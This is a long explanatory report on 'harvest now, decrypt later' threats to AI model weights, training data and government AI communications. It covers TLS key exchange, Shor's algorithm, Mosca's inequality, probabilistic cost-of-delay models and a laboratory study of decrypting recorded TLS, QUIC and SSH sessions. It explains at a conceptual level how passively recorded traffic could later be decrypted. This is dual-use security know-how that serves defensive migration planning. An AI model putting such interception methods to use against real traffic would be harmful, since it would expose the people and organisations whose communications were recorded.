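# Harvest now, decrypt later: how long AI secrets must stay secret

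## What is recorded, and why it may become readable later

Harvest now, decrypt later (HNDL) means recording encrypted data today in order to decrypt it when the means exist. An encrypted connection begins with a key exchange, in which the two sides agree on a shared secret key. For decades, nearly every key exchange has relied on either RSA or Diffie–Hellman, the latter now usually in its elliptic-curve form. A large and reliable enough quantum computer would break both. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the body that sets the internet's technical standards, states that no such machine is available yet. However, an attacker can keep recorded data until one is, and decrypt it then.

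The network traffic of companies that train the most capable AI models, and of governments that buy from them, regulate them or compete over them, includes a lot that a foreign intelligence service would like to read. How much of it is exposed depends first on what a recording of the traffic contains.

### One encrypted connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, and much of the traffic between machines also uses it. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla) sets out the current standard. The client, such as a browser, sends an opening message with a random number, a list of the ciphers it supports and one or more "key shares". A key share is the public half of a freshly made pair of numbers, and the client keeps the private half. The server answers with a key share of its own. Both messages cross the network unencrypted.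 Each side then combines its private number with the other side's public one, and both arrive at the same secret.

Diffie–Hellman lets two strangers agree on a secret key while someone listens. In an example with small numbers, both sides publicly agree to use powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11.

- The client picks the private number 4. Since 2⁴ = 16, it sends the remainder, 5.
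- The server picks the private number 7. Since 2⁷ = 128, it sends the remainder, which also happens to be 7.
- The client raises the server's 7 to the power 4, gets 2,401, and keeps the remainder, 3.
- The server raises the client's 5 to the power 7, gets 78,125, and keeps the remainder, 3.

Both now hold the number 3, which was never sent. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 5 and 7, and to work out the 3 must find the power of 2 that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. This is the discrete logarithm problem. With numbers this small, anyone can solve it by trying each power in turn, but with numbers of the size used in practice, no publicly known method on an ordinary computer finishes in any useful time. The elliptic-curve version uses points on a curve instead of remainders and otherwise works the same way.

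Both sides derive a set of symmetric keys from the shared secret, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. The server proves its identity, and the two sides then send data in chunks encrypted with a symmetric cipher, commonly AES.

Someone tapping the line can record the two opening messages, which contain both public values, and the ciphertext that follows. The tap also reveals the timing and amount of traffic, because TLS does not hide the length of what it carries unless the endpoints add padding. The victim will probably never know. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) notes that passive taps on fibre-optic cables set off no alerts and leave no forensic trace.

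### What a quantum computer would change

A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is one large and reliable enough to break today's RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in a practical amount of time. It would be much faster than an ordinary computer only on a narrow set of problems, including those that key exchange now relies on.

The method is Shor's algorithm, and RSA is the easiest example. An RSA public key contains a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Barzen and Leymann (2024), in *Post-Quantum Security*, explain how this problem reduces to finding a repeating pattern. For n = 15, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor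 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5, and these are the two primes. Some starting numbers give nothing useful, in which case one tries another. An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find the length of the pattern when n has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can find that length quickly using the quantum Fourier transform. The same approach finds discrete logarithms, so it also breaks Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography.

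To decrypt an old recording, an attacker would read the client's public value from the opening message and run Shor's algorithm to get the client's private number. Combining that number with the server's public value, which is also in the recording, gives the shared secret. TLS derives its symmetric keys from the shared secret and the messages exchanged, so the attacker could repeat the derivation, get the same AES keys the two sides used, and decrypt the data. Blanco-Romero and colleagues ran the whole sequence in a laboratory, using a simulated result for the quantum step, and recovered the plaintext.

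Quantum computers are not much help in attacking the symmetric cipher directly. The best quantum method for guessing a key, Grover's algorithm, takes about the square root of the usual number of steps, which brings a 128-bit key down from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Even that is impractical because the steps have to run one after another, and sharing the work among 256 quantum computers would make it only 16 times faster. Banerjee and colleagues report that experts generally consider 128-bit AES secure in practice, and they call the belief that keys must double in length a misconception. Blanco-Romero and colleagues are more cautious and describe symmetric ciphers as secure "at doubled key sizes"; the French and American security agencies also recommend 256-bit keys. With either key length, an attacker will target the key exchange instead.

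Mathematicians could in principle still find a flaw in the cipher itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack, found with an AI model, on a version of AES that scrambles the data fewer times than the real one. The attack does not affect any system in use.

### Why forward secrecy does not help

Stealing the server's key is a simpler way to read old recordings, and security engineers have long worried about it. In an older mode of TLS, the client chose a secret and sent it encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key. Anyone who later obtained that key could read every recorded session it had protected. TLS 1.3 removed this mode. The two sides now generate fresh key shares for each connection and erase the private halves afterwards, and the server uses its long-term key only to prove its identity. This provides forward secrecy,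 which means that stealing the long-term key does not expose past sessions.

Forward secrecy protects much less against a quantum computer, because the attacker can compute the private number from the public value in the recording, even after the server has erased the private number. The attacker still has to solve a separate problem for each session, whereas one stolen or broken RSA key used to open years of traffic. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much each run of the quantum computer costs and how many sessions contain what the attacker wants.

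The same distinction matters if a mathematical advance, rather than a quantum computer, makes recordings readable. Such an advance has become harder to dismiss. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that AI agents working with cryptographers had found a more efficient way to factor RSA keys of a size now considered obsolete, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. Three weeks later, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was reviewing claims, unconfirmed as of 30 November 2026, that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA as well. Even if the claims proved true, a method that only factors RSA keys would not open a recorded TLS 1.3 session, since RSA plays no part in its key exchange. It would open recordings from the older mode,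 where factoring one key would open every recorded session that relied on it.

### The AI secrets, and where they travel

Four kinds of AI secret come up again and again in discussions of espionage, and they move over networks in quite different ways.

**Model weights** are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever has them can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, singled them out because they embody all the computing power, data and know-how that went into training. It cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run it. The files run to terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that this makes them too large to memorise or read out over the telephone, so a thief has to move them in bulk.

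Owners of model weights also have to move them. Large training runs can now span several sites. *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes, describes Google training one model across data centres, with a full copy in each large group of chips, and quotes a Microsoft executive on joining data centres around the world through a dedicated wide-area network. In an arrangement like Google's, the steady traffic would consist mostly of weight updates that the copies exchange to stay in step, but the weights themselves must also reach each site at some point. Finished models then go to whoever runs them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats the model's owner and the company hosting the service as separate parties, and explains that the computation needs full access to the weights, so the weights have to reach the host.

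Some models are deployed on customers' own premises. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to deploy a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories*). By August, OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Such a model can be sent over a network or carried on a disk, but an eavesdropper can record only the network transfer. A transfer of several terabytes between two known buildings is easy to pick out, even for someone who cannot yet decrypt it.

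**Training data** are the text, images, code and human judgements from which a model learns. They travel from suppliers and storage services to the training site, and between sites. Much of this is hardly secret because, as RAND notes, developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, who can sell them to others. The sensitive data are more likely to be those a company commissioned for itself, or its users' conversations where it trains on them, which cross the public internet whenever somebody types a question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) lists the data that pass through a running model, along with weights and algorithms, as things to keep confidential.

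**Algorithmic insights** are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, including which experiments failed. A useful one might fit in a paragraph, so an eavesdropper can store this material very cheaply. But staff share it through chat messages, email, video calls, shared documents and code repositories, and the eavesdropper may have trouble finding it among everything else they wrote that day. RAND makes a related point about a model's architecture, its structure before training begins: many researchers and engineers have to know it, and one of them could memorize it and take it with them. A rival could also get the insights by hiring one of the researchers.

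**Government communications about AI** include test results, incident reports, procurement plans, negotiating positions and intelligence assessments. They pass between ministries, between allied governments, and between AI laboratories and public agencies. Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, worked with OpenAI to assess the reasoning abilities of the o1 model before the lab took delivery of anything. Work like that produces drafts, emails and calls between a company's network and a government's. These messages may be valuable more for what they reveal about a government's intentions or sources than for what they say about the model.

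### Stored files

All of this concerns data in transit, whereas a stored file often involves no key exchange. If a company encrypts its weights with AES under a key that it generated locally and never sent anywhere, a thief who copies the encrypted file has to break AES itself. If the company sends that file over a TLS connection, a quantum computer could remove the TLS encryption, but the file would still be encrypted with AES. A link between two buildings is protected in the same way if somebody installed the key by hand at both ends.

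The protection holds only if the key itself was stored and sent securely, though. Systems often store a file's key next to the file, encrypted under an RSA or elliptic-curve public key, or fetch it over the network from a key server. An attacker with a CRQC could decrypt the stored key directly, or recover the fetched key from a recording of the connection that delivered it.

### Post-quantum and hybrid key exchange

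Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary hardware and are designed to resist quantum computers. The main US-standardised method for key exchange is ML-KEM, which Alagic, Dang and Moody specified in a federal standard in August 2024. The client sends a public key, and the server uses it to produce a secret and a scrambled version of that secret, which the client unscrambles with its private key. Breaking ML-KEM means solving a problem on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Barzen and Leymann give the intuition that a system of linear equations is easy to solve, but becomes very hard when a small random error is added to each equation, as far as anyone knows for quantum computers too.

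Post-quantum methods have had less scrutiny than the older ones, so they may have undiscovered weaknesses. Tangermann reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement on the security of post-quantum encryption, but not whether it involved an immediate threat. To guard against undiscovered weaknesses, many systems use hybrid key exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron) describes how to run the two exchanges side by side, join the two secrets end to end, and derive the session keys from the result. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, 2026) specifies the details for ML-KEM. In the most widely used combination, each method contributes 32 bytes to a 64-byte secret. Someone who recorded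 the session and later acquired a CRQC could work out the elliptic-curve half but would still lack the 32 bytes from ML-KEM.

Both ends have to support the hybrid method, or the connection typically falls back to the old one. The same standards work treats digital signatures separately. A digital signature is a value computed with a private key that lets others check who issued a message or file and that it is unaltered. TLS uses one to prove the server's identity. Nobody can impersonate a server in a conversation that is already over, so the timetable for replacing signatures differs from the one for protecting traffic that may be recorded.

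Switching to hybrid key exchange protects what an organisation sends from that day on. It doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, and neither will any later patch or key change. The risk from those recordings depends on whether someone becomes able to break the old key exchange while the contents still need to be secret.

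## Mosca's inequality and its extensions

The usual way to compare how long a secret matters with how long its encryption will hold goes back to Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*. In this short note, based on a conference talk, Michele Mosca argued that the world has to replace its breakable cryptography before large quantum computers exist, and that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time have to switch even sooner. Mosca's inequality is a rule for how much sooner. It needs three numbers of years:

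- the secrecy lifetime, X, which is how long a piece of information must stay secret after someone sends it
- the migration time, Y, which is how long the organisation will go on sending data under breakable key exchange
- the arrival time, Z, which is how long it will be until someone can break that key exchange.

If X + Y > Z, an attacker who records the traffic will be able to read some of it too soon.

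The last item the organisation sends before it finishes migrating goes out at year Y and must stay secret for X years, until year Y + X. If the attacker can break the key exchange at year Z, before Y + X, the item becomes readable while it still needs to be secret. Anything sent earlier with the same lifetime expires earlier, so if the last item is safe, the earlier ones are too.

Y is irrelevant for data that an attacker has already recorded. An item sent today must stay secret until year X, so all that matters is whether X is greater than Z.

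*A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (Bouke, 2026) restates Mosca's inequality as a deadline. To protect an item, an organisation must switch to post-quantum cryptography within Z − X, where Z is the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption and X is how long the item must stay secret. If X is longer than Z, the deadline has already passed.

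### A dated example

Suppose an AI company and a foreign ministry each begin a three-year migration in January 2027 (Y = 3). The company sends model weights that are worth protecting for a year and a half (X = 1.5), and the ministry sends diplomatic cables that must stay secret for 25 years (X = 25). These lifetimes are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows what happens if a CRQC arrives in January 2034 (Z = 7) or in January 2030 (Z = 3).

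| Item | Must stay secret until | CRQC in January 2034 | CRQC in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent in January 2027 | July 2028 | Safe | Safe |
| Weights sent at the end of 2029 | July 2031 | Safe | Readable 1.5 years too soon |
| Cable sent in January 2027 | January 2052 | Readable 18 years too soon | Readable 22 years too soon |
| Cable sent at the end of 2029 | January 2055 | Readable 21 years too soon | Readable 25 years too soon |

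The weights pass the first test, since 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 is less than 7, but fail the second, since 4.5 is more than 3. They fail only because of Y, the migration time. Weights sent in January 2027 would stop needing secrecy well before even the earlier machine arrived. Only weights sent from July 2028 onwards are at risk, so the company could avoid that risk by finishing its migration by then.

The cables fail both tests, and would fail them even if the ministry could migrate overnight. If the machine arrives in January 2034, X + Y exceeds Z by 21 years. Cables sent during a period of that length, from January 2009 to the end of 2029, would become readable too soon. Eighteen of those years have already passed. Migrating faster would protect more of the cables not yet sent, but the secrecy of those already sent depends on whether anybody recorded them.

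### How short the migration time can be

Three years may be too pessimistic a migration time for an AI company. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies were bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years out to the first half of 2027, and that critical systems would finish earlier. With Y = 0.5, the weights in the example also pass the second test, because 1.5 + 0.5 is less than 3.

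However, Y depends on whichever end of a connection migrates last. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in March Google moved its recommended deadline to 2029. An executive order described in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to move key exchange on their most important systems, but it does not cover national security systems. An AI company that finishes in June 2027 might therefore exchange emails and test results with an agency under the old key exchange for another three and a half years. These messages are also the most likely to need to stay secret for a long time.

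Organisations also have to migrate to encryption that will last. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems related to those behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed group of cryptographers, concluded that against the current standard the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends that organisations keep migrating, choose the highest security level they can support and use hybrids. If somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM, its arrival would set a separate deadline for recorded traffic that relied on ML-KEM alone, and the migration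 time, Y, would start again.

### Replacing the arrival date with a probability

Mosca's inequality gives a yes-or-no answer, but it needs a single value for Z, which nobody knows. In the example, the weights fail the test if the machine arrives in 4.4 years and pass if it arrives in 4.6. No forecast comes close to that precision. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), which studies the quantum threat to cryptocurrencies, finds that expert surveys centre on 2038–2040, while a calculation from trends in hardware and algorithms centres on 2052. Grover and colleagues, who all have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, estimate that the risk to RSA will pass 50% between 2030 and 2032. The rule also treats a secret that becomes readable a week too soon the same as one that becomes readable twenty years too soon.

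One natural fix is to replace the date with a curve F(t), the probability that a CRQC exists within t years. The probability that a recording made today becomes readable within its secrecy lifetime X is then F(X). Several recent models do this and add other terms.

*A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat* (Rufino, Marcelino and Garcia, 2026) multiplies the probability that a CRQC arrives while the data still have value by the probability that the attacker then exploits the data before the defender makes them worthless, for instance by changing the passwords they contain. The second probability is VᵃEᵇ / (VᵃEᵇ + θ), where V is the share of the organisation's systems using breakable cryptography, E is how easily an outsider can reach its traffic, and θ grows with the rate at which harvested data lose their use. The exponents a and b set how strongly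 V and E count.

Multiplying V and E is the best idea in this model, because an organisation is at risk only if its key exchange is weak and someone can record its traffic. Many security scores add the two instead, so a company could score badly for old cryptography on a link that no outsider can reach.

The model works less well for short-lived secrets. Rufino and colleagues use a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for the arrival time, with a 10% chance that the machine arrives more than ten years before the median. If the median is ten years from now, the distribution implies a 10% chance that the machine already exists. That 10% accounts for most of the estimated risk to a one-year secret but little of the risk to a 25-year secret. The calculation also leaves out the value that data loses during the wait, so a machine that arrives in the last month of the data's life counts the same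 as one that arrives in the first.

### The cost-of-delay model

Security teams rank ordinary weaknesses by expected yearly loss in dollars, but they usually rank quantum risks by a score with no units, so they can't compare the two. In *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, Shaw (2026), an independent researcher, puts both in dollars per year by asking what each further year of delay would cost.

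For ordinary theft, the cost is λV. Here V is the loss if an asset's data get out (not the V of the previous model), and λ is the rate at which such leaks happen, so λ = 0.05 means about a 5% chance per year. For harvested traffic, the cost is

r × h × I(κ, L).

The value of new data sent each year is r, which is V multiplied by the turnover, the share of the value that is new each year. The share of the traffic that an eavesdropper can record is h. L is the secrecy lifetime, the same quantity as Mosca's X. The last factor is the probability that a quantum computer is what exposes the data, adjusted for how far off the loss is:

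I(κ, L) = ∫₀ᴸ f(t) e^(−κt) dt.

In the integral, f(t) is the density of the arrival time, so f(t) multiplied by a short interval gives the probability that a CRQC arrives in that interval. κ is the leak rate λ plus a discount rate, which makes later losses count for less. If the discount rate is zero, e^(−κt) is the probability that the data have not leaked by some other route after t years. The integral is then the sum, over every moment until the data expire, of the chance that a CRQC arrives at that moment multiplied by the chance that the data are still secret.

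Mosca's rule for recorded data is the special case in which nothing leaks by other routes, there is no discounting, and the arrival date is certain to be Z. The integral then equals 1 when L is greater than Z and 0 when L is less.

The formula depends on five assumptions:

1. The arrival time follows a continuous probability distribution that starts from zero today.
2. Leaks by ordinary routes happen at a constant rate.
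3. Those leaks are independent of when the quantum computer arrives.
4. Data keep their full value until the end of their lifetime and are then worth nothing.
5. Only the recordable share of the traffic is exposed to a quantum attacker.

The quantum term is exactly zero if the key exchange is already quantum-safe.

#### Fitting the arrival curves

Shaw models the arrival time with a Weibull distribution, a standard choice for time to failure. The probability of arrival by time t is F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β), where α stretches the curve over time and β sets its shape. Because β is greater than 1 here, the chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't happened already, rises over time.

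Two points are enough to fix such a curve. Shaw takes them from a 2025 survey in which 26 experts put the chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The upper ends of these ranges give what this report calls the earlier curve, and the lower ends give the later curve. For the earlier curve, −ln(1 − 0.49) = 0.673 and −ln(1 − 0.70) = 1.204. Dividing the logarithm of 1.204/0.673 by the logarithm of 15/10 gives β = 1.433, and therefore α = 13.18 and a median of 10.2 years. The later curve has α = 17.90, β = 1.912 and a median of 14.8 years.

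The two curves can then supply probabilities for any lifetime:

| Years from today | Later curve | Earlier curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 8% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 49% |
| 15 | 51% | 70% |
| 25 | 85% | 92% |

Only the rows for 10 and 15 years come from the experts. Shaw points out that everything beyond 15 years is extrapolation, and so is everything before 10. For most AI secrets the early years matter most, and the probabilities for those years depend on the choice of a Weibull curve. Another curve through the same two points could easily double or halve the probability at two years.

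#### Secrets that leak some other way first

If a spy photographs a cable in year four, an attacker who decrypts a recording of it in year twelve gains little, because the secret has already been lost. Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem, and Shaw's main addition to earlier scores is to model it that way.

The effect is large for long-lived secrets. Suppose a cable must stay secret for 25 years and has a 5% yearly rate of leaking by ordinary routes. Considered alone, the chance of such a leak over the 25 years is 71%, and the chance that a CRQC arrives is 85–92%. Both happen in many futures, so the two chances can't simply be added, which would give an impossible 156–163%. The integral gives a 46–58% chance that the CRQC arrives before the cable leaks. For a government that already loses many of its secrets to leakers and hackers, harvested traffic therefore adds rather less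 risk than the arrival curve alone suggests.

The same reasoning shows when the quantum risk should come first. Shaw proves that each asset has a threshold, which doesn't depend on the asset's value. If the asset's ordinary leak rate is below that threshold, the quantum term is larger than the ordinary one. The threshold is at most the turnover times the recordable share times F(L). If weights last 18 months and are fully replaced over that time, two thirds of their value is new each year. If an attacker can also record all the traffic, the threshold is at most 2.9% per year on the earlier curve and 0.6% on the later one. By this reasoning, a company that puts its yearly risk of ordinary weight theft above 3% should spend its next dollar on preventing ordinary theft, at least for traffic it sends this year.

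The independence assumption is doubtful here. Shaw notes that it fails for a state with both kinds of capability. The governments most able to build a secret quantum computer are also among the best at breaking into networks, and a government that already has the weights doesn't need a recording.

### Four case studies

Shaw applied the model to four public software systems. None of them involves AI, but their data have very different median lifetimes: 50 years for MOSIP, a national identity platform; 20 for OpenMRS, used for medical records; 10 for Apache Fineract, used for core banking; and 4 for Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop.

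The quantum term made the biggest difference in the identity platform. Enrolment centres send registration packets, which include biometric data, across a network under an RSA-based key. Few attackers target the packets directly, so the ordinary cost of delay was about $10,000 per year. But the packets must stay secret for 50 years, and the quantum cost was about $801,000. This moved them from sixth place on the list to first, although another asset overtook them at discount rates of 5% or more.

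In the medical system, off-site backups moved from eighth place to fourth, with a quantum cost of about $432,000 per year, compared with $100,000 for ordinary theft. They outranked a database link only if the median arrival date was before about 2039 or the discount rate was below 0.7%. In the banking system, the quantum term increased the costs but did not change the ranking of the assets. In the web shop, ordinary theft cost more than quantum decryption for every asset.

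Shaw then varied the inputs to test whether the quantum term changed the ranking more than ordinary disagreement between two analysts would. It did so only for the identity platform, where its effect was 1.36 times that of analyst disagreement, compared with 0.14 to 0.46 times for the other systems. The model therefore supports moving a few long-lived, easily recorded assets to the top of the list, but gives little reason to reorder the rest.

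Shaw calculated how much each input contributed to the uncertainty in the quantum cost of each system's most important asset. The asset's value and turnover together explained 73–91% of the variance, and the arrival date only 3–17%. For these systems, an organisation would therefore learn more from finding out what its data are worth than from another forecast of quantum computing.

That finding does not carry over to model weights. The arrival date matters little for data that last 30 to 50 years because a CRQC will almost certainly arrive within that time on either curve. The two curves put the probability of arrival within 25 years at 85% and 92%, but within 18 months at 0.9% and 4.3%, a nearly fivefold difference. The 73% came from the web shop, which has the shortest lifetimes of the four, and the arrival date would probably account for an even larger share for weights. The shares also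 depend on how widely Shaw let each input vary. Turnover could range from a third of the central guess to three times it, so it was bound to account for a large share.

Shaw acknowledges the study's weaknesses. One analyst, helped by a language model, chose all of the inputs from public documentation, and no organisation supplied data. Turnover, which strongly affects the results, had no published source. Shaw checked the calculation thoroughly, with simulations and a second implementation, but these checks can only show that the arithmetic is right. No dataset links the scores to actual harm, and one is unlikely to appear soon because nobody is known to have decrypted harvested traffic with a quantum computer.

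### Secrets that lose their value gradually

Shaw's fourth assumption, that data keep their full value until a fixed date, is reasonable for a record that the law protects for 25 years. It describes model weights poorly, because they lose value gradually as better models come out. A simple alternative is to assume that a secret loses the same fraction of its remaining value each year. If the value half-life is one year, a quarter of the value is left after two years and about a thousandth after ten.

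Adapting the integral to this is easy. After t years the remaining share of the value is e^(−δt), where the decay rate δ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. If the machine arrives at time t, that is the share the attacker gets. Averaging over all possible arrival times gives

expected share lost = ∫₀^∞ f(t) e^(−δt) dt.

This is Shaw's integral with δ in place of κ and no cut-off date. Obsolescence and an earlier leak both reduce what a late attacker can gain, and the mathematics is the same for each. Adding the two rates accounts for both.

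The next table gives results for recordings of several kinds of AI secret. The half-lives are illustrative assumptions. Each range runs from the later curve to the earlier one, and each figure assumes that an attacker recorded the transfer and that the secret did not leak any other way. The last column is for an item that the organisation sends three years from now, still under breakable key exchange, and gives the loss as a share of the item's value when sent.

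| Secret | Assumed loss of value | Sent today | Sent in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method that rivals soon rediscover | Half-life of 6 months | 0.4–2% | 5–15% |
| Model weights | Half-life of 1 year | 1–5% | 7–19% |
| Records of failed experiments | Half-life of 2 years | 5–12% | 12–27% |
| Specially commissioned training data | Half-life of 5 years | 19–31% | 29–44% |
| Users' private conversations | Half-life of 10 years | 39–50% | 48–61% |
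| Diplomatic cable about AI | Full value for 25 years, then none | 85–92% | 90–95% |

For weights sent today, the average loss is 1.4% of their value on the later curve and 4.9% on the earlier one. If a leading model's weights are worth $1 billion to the adversary, a recording made today is worth $14–49 million on average, before subtracting the cost of recording and decryption. A 20% yearly rate of ordinary leaks would reduce the average loss to 0.9–3.5%.

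Using a single best guess for Z in Mosca's inequality would miss almost all of the expected loss for weights with a one-year half-life. On the earlier curve, the median arrival is 10.2 years away, by which time these weights have kept less than a thousandth of their value. The expected loss is more than fifty times that, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that a CRQC arrives within the first few years. For someone protecting weights, whether a CRQC could exist by 2029 therefore matters much more than whether the median is 2037 or 2041. Neither question matters much for someone protecting diplomatic cables.

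The last column includes Y, the migration time. Waiting three years raises the expected loss on each transfer of weights about fourfold or fivefold, because by then a CRQC may be close or may already exist. For the cable, the same delay adds only a few percentage points. The dated example shows the same pattern, since the weights failed because of migration time and the cable failed regardless. The figures for weights are probably somewhat too high, because a company would stop using the old key exchange if it learned that a CRQC existed, although it would not find out about one that a government built in secret.

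Exponential decay is also a simplification. The value of weights may fall in steps, each time a rival releases something better, and an old model could stay useful for years to someone looking for ways to attack its successors. A single half-life can't describe a secret that loses most of its commercial value in a year but keeps a little intelligence value for decades. One can instead split the value into two parts and apply the formula to each. If 90% of the value has a one-year half-life and the other 10% has a ten-year half-life, the expected loss rises from 1–5% to about 5–9%.

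### The curves are older than the events of late 2026

Both curves are based on answers that experts gave in 2025 to a question about quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026), the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified networks, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography. It urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement with two other bodies, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Sabin noted that the agency did not name the companies or the algorithms.

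Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies did not say which systems are affected, or whether an attacker could use the weaknesses to decrypt a recorded session.

A mathematical attack on key exchange could also expose recorded traffic, so Z is the time until either that attack or a capable quantum computer arrives, whichever comes first. Nobody outside the companies and the government has much basis for estimating the probability of a mathematical attack, but even a modest chance would matter. Suppose someone finds a practical attack on the elliptic-curve key exchange in recorded traffic at a rate of 5% a year, independently of progress in quantum computing. The expected loss on weights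 with a one-year half-life then rises from 1–5% to 8–11%, and the chance of exposure for the 25-year cable rises from 85–92% to 96–98%.

The new information thus changes the answer most for the secrets that seemed safest. Weights look safe on the survey curves because the experts thought a quantum computer was unlikely within a few years, but a mathematical discovery doesn't depend on anyone building one.

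## Laboratory and network evidence on recording encrypted traffic

Every expected loss calculated so far assumes that the attacker has a usable recording. In March 2026, Blanco-Romero and colleagues at a university in Madrid tested whether an attacker with a quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic, and calculated what it would cost to store the recording until such a computer is available.

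### Decrypting recordings in the laboratory

The team ran clients and servers on one computer and recorded their traffic with tshark, a standard capture tool. To stand in for the quantum computer, they modified the encryption software (OpenSSL and OpenSSH) to log its short-lived private numbers. A separate program received the recording and the logged number, which is what a future attacker would have, and worked out the session's other keys. The team compared these keys byte for byte with those the software had used, and then had tshark decrypt the data.

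They tried this on four protocols: TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3, QUIC and SSH. QUIC is a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, with the TLS 1.3 key exchange built in. Engineers use SSH to log in to remote machines and copy files between them. All four recordings became readable, but how much traffic one recovered secret decrypts varies a lot.

| Protocol | Secret the attacker recovers | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
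| TLS 1.2, older RSA mode | The server's long-term RSA key | Every recorded session that relied on that key |
| TLS 1.3 | One private number from the session | That session, and sometimes parts of later ones |
| QUIC | One private number from the session | That session |
| SSH | One private number from one exchange | The data sent until the next exchange |

The team tested TLS 1.2 only in its RSA mode. TLS 1.2 can also use Diffie–Hellman, which requires an attacker to break each session separately. TLS 1.2 is now only a small part of web traffic. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses measurements from the network company Cloudflare, puts TLS 1.3 and QUIC together at 93.9%.

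The TLS 1.3 row includes later sessions because a client returning to a server it has recently used can start from a key left over from the previous session. The client and server usually add a fresh key exchange, but they can skip it, and any "early data" that the client sends with its opening message is always sent before a fresh exchange. The team broke one session and used the result to derive the key for early data in the next. If a program connects to the same server all day, breaking one session might therefore expose much more than that session, depending on how the program's owner has configured it.

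Recording traffic from a real tap would be less reliable than in the laboratory, where the network lost no packets. TLS and SSH both derive their keys from a hash of the exact opening messages, so an attacker who missed part of them probably could not read any of the session.

### Key updates and rekeying

Long connections change their encryption keys from time to time. In TLS 1.3, each side computes the next key from the current one by a fixed formula, with no new random input. The formula can't be reversed, so a thief who steals the current key can't recover earlier ones. But someone who has broken the opening exchange has the first key and can compute every later key in the connection. QUIC updates its keys in the same way.

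SSH instead runs a complete new Diffie–Hellman exchange inside the open connection. The new private numbers have nothing to do with the old ones, so the attacker needs another run of the quantum computer for each stretch of data. Blanco-Romero and colleagues set OpenSSH to do this every 64 kilobytes and sent a 5-megabyte file. The attacker would have had to break 37 exchanges instead of one, while the recording grew by only 2.1%. (OpenSSH counts padding towards its limit, so the real interval was about 127 kilobytes.)

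### What it costs to keep an archive

Well-encrypted data look random, so an attacker can't compress them to save space. The attacker must also keep the opening messages, which take up about 1.6 kilobytes in TLS 1.2 and at least 5 in SSH. The recording is 3.5 to 8.5 times as large as a message of around a kilobyte, but only a few percent larger than one over 100 kilobytes.

The study uses a commercial cloud service's price of $12.16 per terabyte per year. A state with its own tape library would instead pay about $5.25 per terabyte once, for tape that lasts more than 50 years. At the cloud price, storing 1% of a year's worldwide internet traffic, or 88 exabytes (88 million terabytes), would cost $1.1 billion a year. Storing all of it would cost $107 billion a year.

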